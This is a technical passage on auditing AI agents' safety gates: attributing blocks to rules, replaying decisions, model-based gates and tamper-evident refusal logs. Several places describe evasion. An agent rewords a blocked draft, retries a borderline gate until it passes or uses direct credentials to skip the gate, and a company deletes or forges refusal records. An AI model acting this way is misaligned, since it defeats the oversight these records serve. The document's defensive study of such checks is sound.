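Suppose the company's policy requires the filter to always use the latest version of its rules. The log records the draft and the name of the rule for each of 10,000 blocks, but not the version. The filter may have updated on time, or it may have spent a week using an old version that happened to block the same drafts. Both histories produce the same log, so no analysis of it can tell them apart, and more entries of the same kind wouldn't help.

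The rule version doesn't have to be in every log entry. If the filter logged it each time it loaded new rules, those entries could be enough to identify which version was in force when an action was blocked. The proposition also covers only policies with a mechanical test, such as whether an approval came before an email. This excludes a policy against revealing a customer's identity, which requires judgement about what the text means.

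Investigators can sometimes recover missing information, but rarely about a blocked action. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides statistical signals in text written by several cooperating agents, so that investigators can later tell which agent wrote which part. It attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly without ordinary logs. But the method needs surviving text, so it can't be used on a blocked draft that nobody stored.

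### When two gates would both have blocked

Suppose the first draft contained an account number and was addressed to someone outside the company's approved list, and the company has a rule against each. Either rule alone would have blocked the draft. A natural way to find the cause is the but-for test, under which a rule caused the block only if the draft would have gone out without that rule. Neither rule meets this condition, even though the draft would have gone out if both had been absent.

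It is better to ask here whether each rule alone would have blocked the draft. Both would have, so the auditor can attribute the block to either one and note the overlap. But this requires the results of both rules, and many systems stop checking after the first block. If the account-number rule runs first, the address rule never appears in the log. The auditor would then wrongly conclude that the draft would have gone out without the account-number rule.

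The same gap can mislead the company. If most bad drafts break both rules, the log may show hundreds of blocks by the account-number rule and none by the address rule. A manager might remove the address rule because it seems useless. A draft with no account number could then go to the wrong person because no rule checks the address.

| What the log records | What an auditor learns | What may stay hidden |
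|---|---|---|
| The first match | Which rule blocked first | Whether later rules would also have blocked |
| All matches | Every rule that objected | Which rule took effect, unless the log marks it |
| The decisive rule | Which rule determined the outcome | Whether another rule would have had the same effect |

The first rule that matches an action can differ from the rule that decides the outcome. One rule might send the draft to an employee for approval, and a later rule might block it. If the company's software applies the strictest verdict, the blocking rule decides the outcome even though the approval rule matched first.

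Recording all matches gives the auditor the most information, but running every gate is not always sensible. An employee should not have to review a draft that the filter has already blocked. A gate that limits the number of emails per hour might count one that never went out. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, a catalogue of design patterns for agents, recommends putting authorisation before rate limits, and rate limits before cost accounting.

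A reasonable compromise is to run every automatic rule that has no side effects, record all the results and mark the decisive one. The log should list gates that did not run as "not run", so that an auditor can tell them from gates whose results were not recorded. Nian and colleagues suggest that this may require explicit markers at the start and end of each phase.

### What enforcement theory adds

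Runtime enforcement theory has exact terms for what a gate does. In the model of Aceto and colleagues, a monitor sits between a system and its environment and can treat an action in four ways.

| Notation | What the monitor does | In the email example |
|---|---|---|
| α ▸ α | Lets action α through | The draft goes out unchanged |
| α ▸ τ | Suppresses α, where τ is a silent action | The draft does not go out |
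| α ▸ β | Replaces α with β | The draft goes out with the account number masked |
| • ▸ α | Inserts α, which the system never attempted | The filter sends a warning to the customer |

Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, distinguishes enforcement monitors from verification monitors, which only report violations, and adaptation monitors, which may let a violation happen and then limit the damage. A log entry reading "violation detected" could come from any of the three, so the entry must also record whether the action took effect.

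A good enforcement monitor should be sound, meaning it always enforces the policy, and transparent, meaning it intervenes only when necessary. In an example from Aceto and colleagues, a server must answer each request before it accepts another. One monitor suppresses every request, which prevents violations but also disables a server that was behaving properly. Another suppresses a request only if the server has not yet answered the previous one. An auditor can look for soundness failures among the actions that went through, but needs a record of the suppressions to find transparency failures.

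In the model, a monitor that has no rule for an action lets it through and then permanently stops monitoring. In the example, a message that closes the connection has this effect. A mail filter that worked this way might never block anything again after receiving an unfamiliar type of attachment. The log would show no further blocks, just as it would if the agent were behaving well, so a gate should record when it finds no applicable rule and when it stops checking.

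Aceto and colleagues prove that suppression can enforce a class of safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. But suppression can't make an agent answer a customer, because deleting actions does not produce a reply.

Overlapping rules can also make a monitor unpredictable. In this model, if two branches of a monitor match the same action, either may apply, and they may treat the action differently. A monitor is deterministic if it always treats the same action in the same state the same way. Cassar rewrites a logical formula into an equivalent standard form, then generates monitors from it automatically. He proves that these monitors are deterministic, sound and transparent.

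The company could apply the same idea to its two overlapping rules by replacing them with three separate cases: an account number only, an unapproved address only, and both. Every bad draft then matches exactly one case, and the auditor can see from that case's identifier whether the draft broke one rule or both. However, n overlapping rules can produce up to 2ⁿ − 1 cases, or 1,023 for ten rules. For a long list of rules, recording every rule a draft matches is more practical.

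### Do agent records contain enough?

*DEMM-Bench* tests whether records that look adequate can be used to answer questions about a particular decision. Its 64 artificial cases cover eight kinds of record, including workflow graphs, signed delegation chains and firewall logs. Each kind appears once in complete form and seven times with a fault, such as missing policy records or conflicting identities. Every case has eight questions, covering who acted, on whose authority, what the system requested or blocked, which policy applied, the basis for the decision, which data it touched, which versions were in use and how strong the evidence is.

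A record is sufficient only if it contains enough information to answer every question the case requires. Eight of the 64 records were sufficient. The table shows how several simple tests and the benchmark's own scorer performed. The scorer checks each property separately.

| Test | Records judged sufficient | Wrongly judged sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| A trace exists | 56 | 48 (75% of all cases) |
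| A record has a valid format | 56 | 48 (75%) |
| A ledger entry exists | 40 | 32 (50%) |
| Four standard types of document exist | 8 | 0 |
| A validator for that kind of record passes | 8 | 0 |
| The benchmark's own scorer | 8 | 0 |

The three weakest tests approved all eight cases with missing policy records. In such cases, an auditor has a well-formed log of a block but can't find the rule behind it.

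The percentages are weak evidence about real companies. The benchmark's own rules created both the faults and the correct answers, and its comparison tests were deliberately weak. A test that approved everything would have been wrong in 87.5% of cases, so the 75% figure partly reflects how many faulty records the benchmark contains. The results support the narrower claim that a log can exist, and even be valid, without being enough to answer the auditor's question.

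The benchmark's own scorer never wrongly rated a record as sufficient, but it rates records as insufficient by default, which makes that error unlikely. It classified only 56.25% of the 512 individual properties correctly. It did worst, at 25%, on what the system requested, allowed, blocked or carried out, which is the main question for suppression events. Auditors shouldn't yet rely on a scorer like this to decide whether a record of a block is sufficient.

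### Why a stated reason is weaker than a rule identifier

An auditor can use a rule identifier to look up the rule and apply it again to the recorded inputs. A model's reason for refusing is generated text, which is not guaranteed to match the cause of the refusal. The reason may also change from run to run, as Claude Sonnet 5's reasons for escalating a case did in Khatchadourian's tests.

Explanations attached to classifier refusals are not much more reliable. Anthropic warns that their wording is not stable and advises developers to display it but not to extract information from it. In Anthropic's example for the category "cyber", the explanation is that the request "could enable cyber harm". An AWS example for the same model and category has "restrictions on violative cyber content" instead. A search for either phrase would miss the other refusal, but a search for the category would find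 both.

Asking the model to record its reasoning can cause a refusal. Anthropic has a classifier for requests that try to extract a model's internal reasoning, and lists a "reasoning" field in a tool's input among the common triggers. A company that added such a field to improve its audit log could have more requests blocked. Anthropic suggests asking for a short explanation instead, or using the service's summaries of the model's thinking.

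A category is still much less informative than a rule. "Cyber" covers a whole policy area, and Anthropic acknowledges that harmless security work can trigger it. The documented response doesn't include the classifier's version or the passage that triggered the block. An auditor can therefore tell that a classifier stopped the request, but not whether the block was correct under the policy.

When the model itself refuses, there may be no written rule to cite. The log should then name the model as the deciding component and contain its version, the full request and the full response. The stated reason belongs in a field labelled as the model's explanation, and the rule field should stay empty. If the auditor can still run the same version of the model, they can investigate the cause by running the request many times with one part changed. For example, if the model refuses 18 times out of 20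 with the company's privacy instruction in the prompt and twice out of 20 without it, that is much better evidence that the instruction mattered than the model's own explanation.

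## Running a blocking decision again

To find out why a model refused, an auditor has to run it many times and look for a pattern. A rule-based mail filter is easier to examine because it decides from a few inputs that the company can store. The auditor can run the decision again and expect the same answer, even after the provider has shut down the model that wrote the email draft.

A gate of this kind computes

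d = f(A, P, S)

where A is the proposed action, P is the version of the policy, S is the state of the system at that moment and d is the decision. In the email example, A is the first draft with its recipient, P is the version of the company's rules, and S includes the customer record that the filter compared with the draft. The model's part ended when it proposed the draft. From then on the draft is recorded text, and f does not depend on how the model produced it.

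### What the gate needs as input

The record of an action has to include its details as well as the name of the tool. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which proposes a design for securing agents that manage servers, gives the example of a command that sets how many copies of a service should run. Most numbers are routine, but setting it to zero shuts the service down. The design therefore sends the agent, user, tool, arguments and session details to a policy engine, a program that evaluates written rules.

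Session state is easier to overlook. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* points out that ordinary policy engines judge each request separately. A company may want to stop an agent from sending external email after the agent has read a confidential file, but allow the same email in another session. If the log holds only the email and the rules, with no record that the agent had read the file, a replay would allow an email that the gate had correctly blocked.

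Some of the state comes from other systems, and an auditor may doubt that the gate reported it truthfully. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026), independent services sign the facts a decision depends on. In one example, an agent may release new software only if its tests passed, the tests cover at least 80% of the code, two people approved it, and no review comments or serious security flaws remain open. A third party can later check the signatures and evaluate the rule again. The signatures show which service reported each fact, but not that the fact was true.

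These signed facts expire, so time is also an input. If a replay a month later used the current time, every fact would be out of date and the gate would refuse an action it had originally allowed. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, therefore does not let the gate read the system clock and supplies the time as a recorded value. Chen's gate estimates the possible loss from each action and compares it with a remaining budget. The estimate uses random simulations, so the gate derives their seed from the action, the state, the contract and the version of the estimating program.

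Chen also rounds amounts to six decimal places before comparing them with a limit. Computers usually calculate 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, so without rounding, a total of exactly 30 cents could be counted as exceeding a 30-cent limit. Chen has tested the parts of the system separately but has not yet built the test that would replay whole runs and compare every byte of the audit record.

### How Faramesh repeats a decision

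*Faramesh*, a paper by Amjad Fatmi of the company Faramesh Labs, describes a gate designed around this function. The gate first rewrites each proposed action in a standard (canonical) form. It fills in defaults, puts the fields in a fixed order, replaces synonyms such as "prod" and "production" with one word, and discards the agent's stated reasons. It then hashes the result to produce a fingerprint of the action. The policy engine returns permit, defer or deny. The table shows these steps for a short email.

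| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Canonical form | Three differently written requests become the same text |
| Fingerprint | All three get the same hash |
| Evaluation | Policy version 12 and the current state give "defer" |
| Record | The log stores the fingerprint, policy version, hash of the state, decision, time and hash of the previous record |
| Replay with the same policy and state | Defer |
| Replay with a stricter policy | Deny |
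| Replay with a changed state | Deny |

The tool that sends the email accepts it only with a signed permit for that fingerprint. When an employee approves a deferred email, the approval becomes part of the state and the gate evaluates the action again. A replay can therefore confirm that the gate responded correctly to the approval, but it does not test whether the employee was right to approve the email.

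To replay a decision, the company has to keep the full action, policy and state. The portable record holds only hashes of the action and the state, and nobody can recover an email from its hash. The paper claims at one point that replay needs nothing beyond the record, but it acknowledges the need for the full data when it describes looking up the action, policy and state by their hashes. Fatmi's standard test used a 64 KB state. At that size, storing the states for a million decisions would take about 64 GB if every state were different.

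Some recorded denials will not repeat even when the company has kept everything. If the gate times out or loses contact with its policy store, it denies or defers the action. On replay, the same action, policy and state may give "permit", and an auditor could mistake the difference for tampering. The portable record has no field for the cause of a denial, so a company using this design should add one.

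The record gives the policy version but not the rule that decided the outcome. If the stored inputs are complete, an auditor can also find that rule by replaying the decision under the same version. Suppose a draft broke both the account-number rule and the address rule, but the filter stopped after matching the account-number rule. The auditor can remove that rule and replay the decision. If the filter still blocks the draft, the address rule would have been enough by itself.

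### Which actions count as the same

One of the three requests in Fatmi's example has the body "ok" followed by a space, and an extra field with an empty value. The canonical form drops both. Whoever writes the canonical form decides which differences the gate ignores. Ignoring these two is sensible for an email, because the recipient would not notice them, but a space can matter at the end of a password or the start of a line of Python code.

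The choice affects what the agent can do as well as what the auditor sees. Faramesh allows an action to execute only once per fingerprint unless the policy permits repeats. If the company's agent sends a customer the same one-line reminder in March and April, the second may count as a duplicate. A more serious problem could arise if the canonical form ignored an unfamiliar field that added a hidden recipient, because an approval for the ordinary email would then also cover the version with the extra recipient.

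A form that is too strict has the opposite weakness. If the agent's second draft changes an account number from digits to words, the text is different, so the draft gets a new fingerprint and a fresh evaluation. The gate cannot detect that the agent reworded the passage to avoid a block unless a rule checks for it. Fatmi explicitly leaves interpreting meaning outside the design.

The paper nevertheless gives an example in which an English sentence asking for a software release is converted to the same canonical form as two structured requests. This is hard to do with fixed rules. If a language model did the translation, the same sentence might produce different actions on different days, and the later steps could not correct that. Chen does not allow the gate to call a model. If a proposal is unclear, the gate lists up to five plausible readings in a fixed order and reserves enough money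 for the most expensive one.

### What the tests of Faramesh and Aegis show

Fatmi ran the tests on one Apple M1 computer with invented actions. In the main repeatability test, all 10,000 trials gave the same fingerprint. Ordinary code is expected to do this, and a faulty program that gave every action the same fingerprint would also pass. A stronger test would use several kinds of computer and software versions, and would include pairs of similar actions that should get different fingerprints.

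Making and recording a decision took a median of 2.24 milliseconds, and 95% of decisions took at most 9.61 milliseconds. When Fatmi made the gate time out or switched it off, all 200 test actions were denied or deferred.

The results on bypassing the gate are harder to interpret. Fatmi defines coverage as

coverage = 1 − (executions without a valid permit / all execution attempts)

and reports 0.9993 in normal operation. Taken literally, about seven attempts in 10,000 led to an action that the gate had not permitted. When the test deliberately included attempts to avoid the gate, coverage fell to 0.9987, or 13 in 10,000. Yet the paper also reports that none of 10,000 direct calls to a tool succeeded, which should give a coverage of 1.

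Fatmi attributes the shortfall in normal operation to deliberate faults and malformed requests in the test. The measure may therefore count attempts that the tools rejected, in which case no action bypassed the gate. But the paper does not separate rejected attempts from completed ones, and a coverage below 1 is hard to reconcile with its claim that nothing can bypass the gate. The claim also assumes that every tool checks for a permit. If the company's agent has the password to the mail server, it can send an email directly, and the gate's log will not record it.

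The Aegis firewall, which Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) introduced in *AEGIS*, was tested differently. Aegis extracts all the text from the call's arguments, including text inside nested fields, scans it for signs of risk and then applies the company's policies. Nian and colleagues report that it blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set covering seven categories, including attempts to take data out of the system and to use tools without permission.

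A firewall can score perfectly on small test sets and still miss a fair number of attacks. Even if the 48 attacks were a random sample of real ones, a firewall that missed 6% of attacks would stop all 48 about one time in 20. The set was not random, and an attacker who knows how the firewall works would look for attacks the set doesn't include.

The false alarms matter more for the log. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 10 are attacks, and Aegis stops all 10. At the 1.2% error rate it had on 500 harmless calls, it would also block about 120 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its blocks would be real attacks. An auditor should not treat the number of blocks as a count of prevented incidents. With replay, the company can correct a rule and check that it still catches the 10 attacks while allowing most of the 120 harmless calls.

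The fields Nian and colleagues list for Aegis are the tool's name, its arguments and output, the time and the decision. To run a decision again, the auditor would also need the policy version, which would have to come from another source. Aegis's median delay of 8.3 milliseconds is longer than Faramesh's, but it includes sending each call to a separate service and back, whereas Faramesh ran as one local process.

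The figures for both systems come from their developers. Two of the three people who introduced Aegis also worked on the paper by Nian and colleagues, who acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen their case. A search for Aegis by name found no outside test, though one may exist.

### When the gate is a model

Written rules cannot cover every harmful action, so many gates also use a model. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a gate that applies 170 rules and checks for seven known multi-step attacks. If these are not enough to decide, the gate uses a language model. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gate that runs six checks in a fixed order. The fourth searches for suspicious text patterns, and the fifth uses a language model's scores.

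Designers add a model because rules alone miss many attacks. In an earlier test that *Governed MCP* cites, the pattern search caught only about 13 of 50 adversarial prompts. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, describes Agent-Sentry, which combines a classifier, fixed rules and a language model for unclear cases. Agent-Sentry stopped 94.3% of otherwise successful attacks that hid instructions in the data an agent reads, and it let through 95.1% of harmless executions.

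A model-based gate usually decides by comparing a score with a threshold. Suppose the mail filter uses a model that gives each draft two scores, one for "unsafe" and one for "safe". The filter converts them into a probability and blocks the draft if the probability of "unsafe" is at least 80%. On a second run, the usual rounding differences might change one of the scores slightly.

| | Original run | Second run |
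|---|---|---|
| Score for "unsafe" | 5.40625 | 5.375 |
| Score for "safe" | 4 | 4 |
| Probability of "unsafe" | 80.3% | 79.8% |
| Decision | Block | Allow |

The short number format BF16 can only represent numbers 0.03125 apart between 4 and 8. The two scores for "unsafe" are adjacent values in this format, so the smallest possible change reversed the decision. A draft with a probability of 99% would not be affected. Most drafts may be that clear, but disputes are likely to involve borderline ones.

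Rounding the probability would not solve the problem. Both runs would round to 80% at the nearest whole percentage and get the same decision, but two runs at 79.6% and 79.4% would round to 80% and 79%, so the gate would block one and allow the other. Rounding to six decimal places works for Chen's refunds because real amounts are whole cents, which are never close to a rounding boundary, but a model's scores can fall anywhere, including next to one.

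An auditor can check a blocking decision more thoroughly if the log stores the score and the threshold as well as the decision. If the log records a score of 80.3% and a threshold of 80%, the auditor can repeat the comparison exactly, then run the model again and check that the new score is within an agreed margin of the recorded one. With a margin of one percentage point, a new score of 79.8% supports the record even though it would lead to a different decision. A new score of 40% would need an explanation, such as a new version of the model. If the log contains only the word "block", the auditor cannot tell whether a different decision came from rounding or from a change of model or threshold.

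A company can also have the filter defer borderline drafts to a person. If the filter allows drafts that score below 70%, blocks those above 90% and defers the rest, a small change in the score can turn "allow" into "defer", but not "block" into "allow".

An unstable gate is also a weaker safeguard, because an agent can try again. If a borderline draft has an independent 30% chance of passing on each attempt, its chance of passing at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A gate can prevent this by storing its first verdict and returning it whenever the agent resubmits the same draft. The auditor should then check whether a replay used the stored verdict, because such a replay would confirm only what the gate decided the first time.

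If a gate uses both rules and models, the log should identify which check decided each case. An auditor can then require an exact match when a rule decided, and a score within the agreed margin when a model did. A decision can meet either standard and still be wrong, as Khatchadourian's tests of Jev showed.

### What a stricter policy would have done

After an incident, a company usually tightens its rules and asks whether the new ones would have prevented the incident. Faramesh supports this by evaluating a recorded action under a new policy without executing anything. Fatmi tried this on past actions and found that some that had been permitted were now denied, but does not say how many.

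In the email example, the company might add a rule against account numbers spelled out in words. Replaying the second draft under the new rule gives "deny", so the rule would have blocked that draft. The customer's information might still have leaked, because the agent might have responded to the second refusal with a third draft that the new rule also missed.

The problem is greater when the new policy changes an early decision. Suppose the stricter policy had stopped the agent from looking up the customer's record. The agent would never have seen the account number, so it could not have written either draft. A replay tool can still evaluate both drafts and report two more denials, but these denials are for emails that would not have existed.

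Replay results still apply up to and including the first changed decision, because the agent would have received the same responses before it. Each later result shows only what the gate would have done if the agent had still proposed the same action. Fatmi's argument that replay is sound covers one action at a time, so it does not extend to the rest of a run.

The gate's own state can also diverge. Suppose a gate lets an agent pay out up to $500 in total refunds, and the agent proposes refunds of $300, $150 and $100. Under a stricter policy, any refund over $200 needs approval, and nobody approves the $300 refund.

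| Proposed refund | Original decision | Stricter policy, recorded state | Stricter policy, updated state |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | Permit | Defer | Defer |
| $150 | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| $100 | Deny, since $450 is already spent | Deny | Permit, since only $150 is spent |

If the replay uses the recorded state, it denies the last refund because of money the stricter policy would not have paid out. Updating the state after each decision fixes this, and shows that a stricter rule can lead the gate to permit something it originally denied. But the last column still assumes the agent would have made the same later requests. The agent might have split the $300 into two refunds of $150. Chen's gate is meant to recognise such a split and treat the parts as one refund.

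Chen collects each agent's proposals once and replays them under many budgets. This compares budgets fairly on identical requests but leaves out how the agent would have reacted to a denial. In a separate live test, three models proposed changes to a real database through the same gate. They differed in how many further proposals they made after a denial, so a company cannot apply one standard correction to its replay results.

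Some companies try out a new policy by recording its decisions without enforcing them, which Fatmi calls shadow mode. The same limit applies, because the agent continues past actions the new policy would have blocked. If the shadow log shows 40 denials last month, they may all come from a few runs in which enforcing the first denial would have changed the agent's later actions. Reporting how many runs contain at least one changed decision, and what the first change was in each, is safer.

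The company has to run the agent again to learn what it would have done next. If the same model is still available, the company can replay the recorded run up to the first changed decision, give the agent the new refusal and let the model continue live, with the email tool disconnected. One continuation shows only one possible reaction. If the company runs 20 continuations and the account number gets past the new rule in six, it has a rough estimate of how often the stricter policy would have failed in that situation.

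## Showing that records of refusals are complete and unaltered

An auditor can rerun a blocking decision only if the log still contains it. A company may want to delete a record showing that its agent tried to disclose customer data, or invent blocks to make its safeguards look strict. The auditor therefore needs evidence that nobody altered the recorded entries (integrity) and that nobody left any out (completeness). Cryptography gives strong evidence of integrity but much weaker evidence of completeness.

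### Chaining and signing the entries

In a hash chain, each entry contains a hash that depends on the entry before it. Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, an Internet-Draft on recording agents' actions, gives an exact recipe. The chain hash of record n is

hₙ = H(cₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁ ‖ tₙ ‖ a)

where H is the hash function SHA-256, cₙ is the hash of the record's content, tₙ is the time of the action, a is the agent's identifier and ‖ means joining the values end to end. The first record has no predecessor, so it uses 32 zero bytes instead.

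Suppose the log of the email run has eight entries, and entry 5 is the filter's refusal. If someone changes "block" to "allow" in entry 5, its hash changes and no longer matches the value used in entry 6. Deleting entry 5 breaks the same link. But the hash function is public, so anyone who can rewrite entry 5 can also recalculate the hashes of entries 5 to 8, and the new chain then passes every check.

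A hash chain alone also doesn't reveal whether entries have been removed from its end. *PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that filters what an AI assistant can see on a shared screen and keeps a hash-chained list of its decisions. The paper reports that the chain check detects changed or reordered entries but accepts an empty list or one with its end cut off, and Negi and Beshane claim no protection against either. In the email run, someone could delete entries 5 to 8, and the first four would still form a valid chain because entry 4 doesn't depend on entry 5. The remaining log would show the agent writing a draft, with no record of the filter.

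If the company signs each log entry with a private key, anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it. An intruder without the private key can't rewrite the log, but the company still can. Seyedkazemi Ardebili credits Schneier and Kelsey with a method under which an intruder can't change entries written before the break-in without being detected.

The simplest defence against tampering by the company itself is to give someone else a checkpoint, which is the number of entries in the log and the latest hash. An auditor who holds the checkpoint "8 entries, ending in h₈" would notice if the company later removed or rewrote any of those entries.

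### Merkle trees and receipts

Checking a long chain is slow because linking an old entry to the latest hash means recalculating every hash in between. A Merkle tree avoids this. The log's operator hashes the entries, combines the hashes in pairs, and keeps pairing the results until a single hash, the root, is left.

To prove that entry 5 is in a log of eight entries, the operator supplies three hashes: the hash of entry 6, the combined hash of entries 7 and 8, and the combined hash of entries 1 to 4. The auditor hashes entry 5, combines it with these three in order and compares the result with the signed root. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. *Right to History* (2026) cites a result by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed only a 3 KB proof.

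Steele, Birkholz and colleagues define a standard format for such proofs in *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*. The proof just described is an inclusion proof. A consistency proof shows that the current log begins with an unchanged copy of an older version, so an auditor who kept the old root can detect that someone rewrote or shortened the log. In their example, six hashes are enough to link a log of 20 entries to its later version with 104. A receipt is a proof of either kind signed by the log's operator. It also gives the size of the log, so if a log held only refusals, every receipt would reveal how many there had been.

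*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (SCITT), by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes how to use receipts between organisations. It became an internet standards document, RFC 9943, in June 2026. The architecture was written for software supply chains, but it accepts signed statements about anything. A company signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service, which runs an append-only log. The service checks the signature, checks the statement against its own published registration policy, adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt. It must also keep enough information for an auditor to repeat those checks later.

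The table assumes that the company registered its entries with an honest outside service before anyone tampered with its own copy.

| Tampering | Does a bare chain reveal it? | Does a signed chain reveal it? | Does the outside log reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing one entry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rewriting every entry from one point onwards | No | Only if the person lacks the key | Yes |
| Cutting off the end | No | No | Yes |
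| Presenting an empty log | No | No | Yes |
| Giving two auditors different logs | No | No | Yes |
| Never recording the event | No | No | No |

Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that registration proves only that an issuer produced a statement, not that the statement is true. They also acknowledge that issuers can register some statements and withhold others. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals for the same reason. The recorder protects the events it receives but can't guarantee that it receives them all.

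### One outcome for every request

Kamimura's draft on AI refusals is meant to make omissions easier to detect by starting the record before the outcome of a request is known. Version 04, dated 24 October 2026, is still an individual draft that no standards body has endorsed. When a request arrives, the AI system must write an ATTEMPT entry before any safety check begins. It must later record exactly one outcome with that attempt's identifier: DENY if it refused, GENERATE if it produced the content, or ERROR if something broke. The system signs the entries and should register them with a transparency service.

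If the log is complete, the entries satisfy the completeness invariant:

|ATTEMPT| = |DENY| + |GENERATE| + |ERROR|

where the vertical bars mean "the number of". Each outcome must also refer to exactly one attempt, and no two outcomes may refer to the same attempt. The table applies this to a day with 1,000 requests.

| State of the log | ATTEMPT | DENY | GENERATE | ERROR | Do the totals match? |
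|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1,000 | 40 | 955 | 5 | Yes |
| One refusal is missing | 1,000 | 39 | 955 | 5 | No, the outcomes add up to 999 |
| One refusal is missing, and another appears twice | 1,000 | 40 | 955 | 5 | Yes |
| One refusal and its attempt are both missing | 999 | 39 | 955 | 5 | Yes |
| The system produced an answer but logged a refusal | 1,000 | 41 | 954 | 5 | Yes |

An auditor can't find the duplicated refusal from the totals alone, but will find it by matching each outcome to its attempt. Matching doesn't reveal when an attempt and its refusal are both missing, because every remaining entry still has a match. Kamimura acknowledges this and says that detecting such omissions requires a commitment to the whole set of registered entries, such as the transparency service's log.

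The longer the company waits to register its entries, the longer it has to delete an embarrassing pair before anyone outside has a copy. Kamimura suggests registering once a day for voluntary use, within minutes for regulated systems, and within seconds for the highest assurance. An auditor also needs to know how long a request may stay open, since an attempt without an outcome may just be waiting for a person to review it.

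An earlier version of the draft claimed that logging the attempt first "prevents" selective logging, but version 04 claims only that it makes selective logging detectable among registered attempts. If a system never logs a request, the record will not show the omission. Transparency services do not check the invariant, so an auditor has to obtain all the entries and match them. The receipts for a single refusal prove only that somebody logged that refusal.

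Kamimura knows of no implementation by an outside party. The organisation behind the draft has published its own proof of concept, but nobody has assessed it against the draft's definitions. No regulator, court or auditor has accepted these records as evidence.

Such a log would leave much unresolved in the case that motivated the draft. According to Kamimura, the AI system Grok generated millions of harmful images in January 2026 while its provider claimed that moderation was working. The log would record those images as GENERATE entries, which do not show whether the content was harmful. Someone with a copy of an image could search the log for its hash, but the output hash is optional, and saving the image in another format would change its hash.

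The format also fits the email run poorly, because it covers refusals to generate content. The model generated the first draft, so the log would contain a GENERATE entry but no separate entry for the filter's refusal to send the draft. Emirdag's format covers agents' actions, but the result of an action must be completed, failed, partially completed, reversed or pending confirmation, none of which means that a gate stopped it. A company would have to extend one of the two formats to record the blocked email.

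### A valid refusal record need not give a cause

A DENY entry must contain its type, its own identifier, the time, the system that issued it and the identifier of the attempt. The risk category, risk score and reason are optional, as are the policy and model identifiers in the ATTEMPT entry. The records of all 40 refusals in the example could therefore follow Kamimura's rules, and an auditor could still learn from them only that the system refused something at 40 particular times.

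Filling in the optional fields helps, but it does not make a refusal attributable. Kamimura's sample refusal gives the category as non-consensual intimate imagery, a score of 0.94 and the reason "Content policy violation detected". An auditor could not tell from this which component blocked the request, which rule it applied or what score would have been low enough to pass. Another optional field shows whether a human reviewer was involved, but not who. A company that wants attributable refusals should add the component, rule and version as extra fields, which the format permits. It could also choose a transparency service whose registration policy rejects entries without them.

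The ATTEMPT entry must contain a hash of the prompt, but Kamimura forbids storing the prompt itself, so that the log doesn't become a collection of harmful material. Like Faramesh's hashed records, the entry alone therefore can't support replay. It also can't show whether the refusal was justified.

The hash is still useful if the text survives somewhere else. A user who kept the prompt can give it to the auditor, who hashes it, checks the hash against the log and then runs the gate on the prompt. The text must be identical, because even one added space would change the hash. The draft is not entirely clear on whether the ban covers only the log or every copy the company holds, though its stated purpose suggests only the log. If so, the company can keep the text in a separate store with restricted access and its own deletion date, which data-protection law may require.

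Hashing also protects short or predictable text less well than it seems to. Someone who knows the wording of the blocked email except for an eight-digit account number can use an ordinary computer to hash all 100 million possibilities in minutes and see which one matches. Kamimura recommends access controls, limits on queries and short retention against such guessing. Adding a long secret random value to the text before hashing would protect it better, as long as the company keeps the value for the auditor.

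### Publishing the results of test attacks

A company can also attack its own system and publish what happened, instead of recording refusals of real requests. *Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, defines a signed document for this called a refusal digest. The company runs a published set of attacks, or probes, each against a fresh and isolated copy of the system that governs its agents. For each probe, the digest contains a description of the attack, the rule that should stop it, the exact error message and the complete list of events the system recorded. It also lists the types of event that would have appeared if the attack had succeeded.

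In the email example, one probe might try to send a customer's account number to an outside address, with "email sent" as the forbidden event. The list of events would show only the test customer and the draft. Anyone with the company's public key can check the digest without contacting the company. The checker confirms that the document has the right structure, that the signature and the hash of every event are correct, that no forbidden event appears under a refused attack, and that the totals match the individual results.

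A valid digest can still record a failure. If the system stops 11 of 12 attacks, the remaining attack gets the result "unexpected_pass" and the digest still passes all of these checks. To find out whether the safeguards held, a reader must also compare the number of refusals with the number of attempts.

The signature alone would not stop a company from running the probes once and republishing the same events every week. Each digest in the current format therefore contains a seed, a 32-byte value that determines details such as the test identifiers and the order of independent steps. Monday's seed might require a test customer called c-81f and Tuesday's one called c-3d0. If the company put Monday's events into Tuesday's digest, the checker would calculate c-3d0 from the new seed, find c-81f in the events and reject the digest. The attacks never change, so readers can compare one run with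 the next.

The seed gives weaker evidence about when a run took place. The company chooses the seed, so it could run a year's worth of probes in one afternoon, each with its own seed, and publish one digest a week with false dates. Sabey recommends calculating each seed from the previous digest, which fixes the order of the runs, but the company could still calculate the whole series in advance. Registering a digest with a transparency service proves only that it existed by a certain date, so it could have been created earlier. An auditor could rule out earlier runs by sending the company a random seed on the day of the test, which the format allows.

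Sabey states three larger limits. First, the company attests its own run, so readers have to trust that the run happened. Because the rules for using the seed are public and signatures on individual events are optional, a dishonest company could invent a list of events that fits the seed without running any attacks. Second, the digest covers only the attacks it contains, at the times they took place. Third, the digest does not identify which software build the company tested, so the deployed system may be a different one. Sabey proposes signatures from independent testers and a hash of the deployed software as remedies.

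| | Kamimura | Sabey |
|---|---|---|
| What the record covers | Requests the system received in use | Attacks that the company chose |
| What it contains about the request | A hash | A description of the attack and all recorded events |
| Cause of the refusal | Optional | The exact error message is required |
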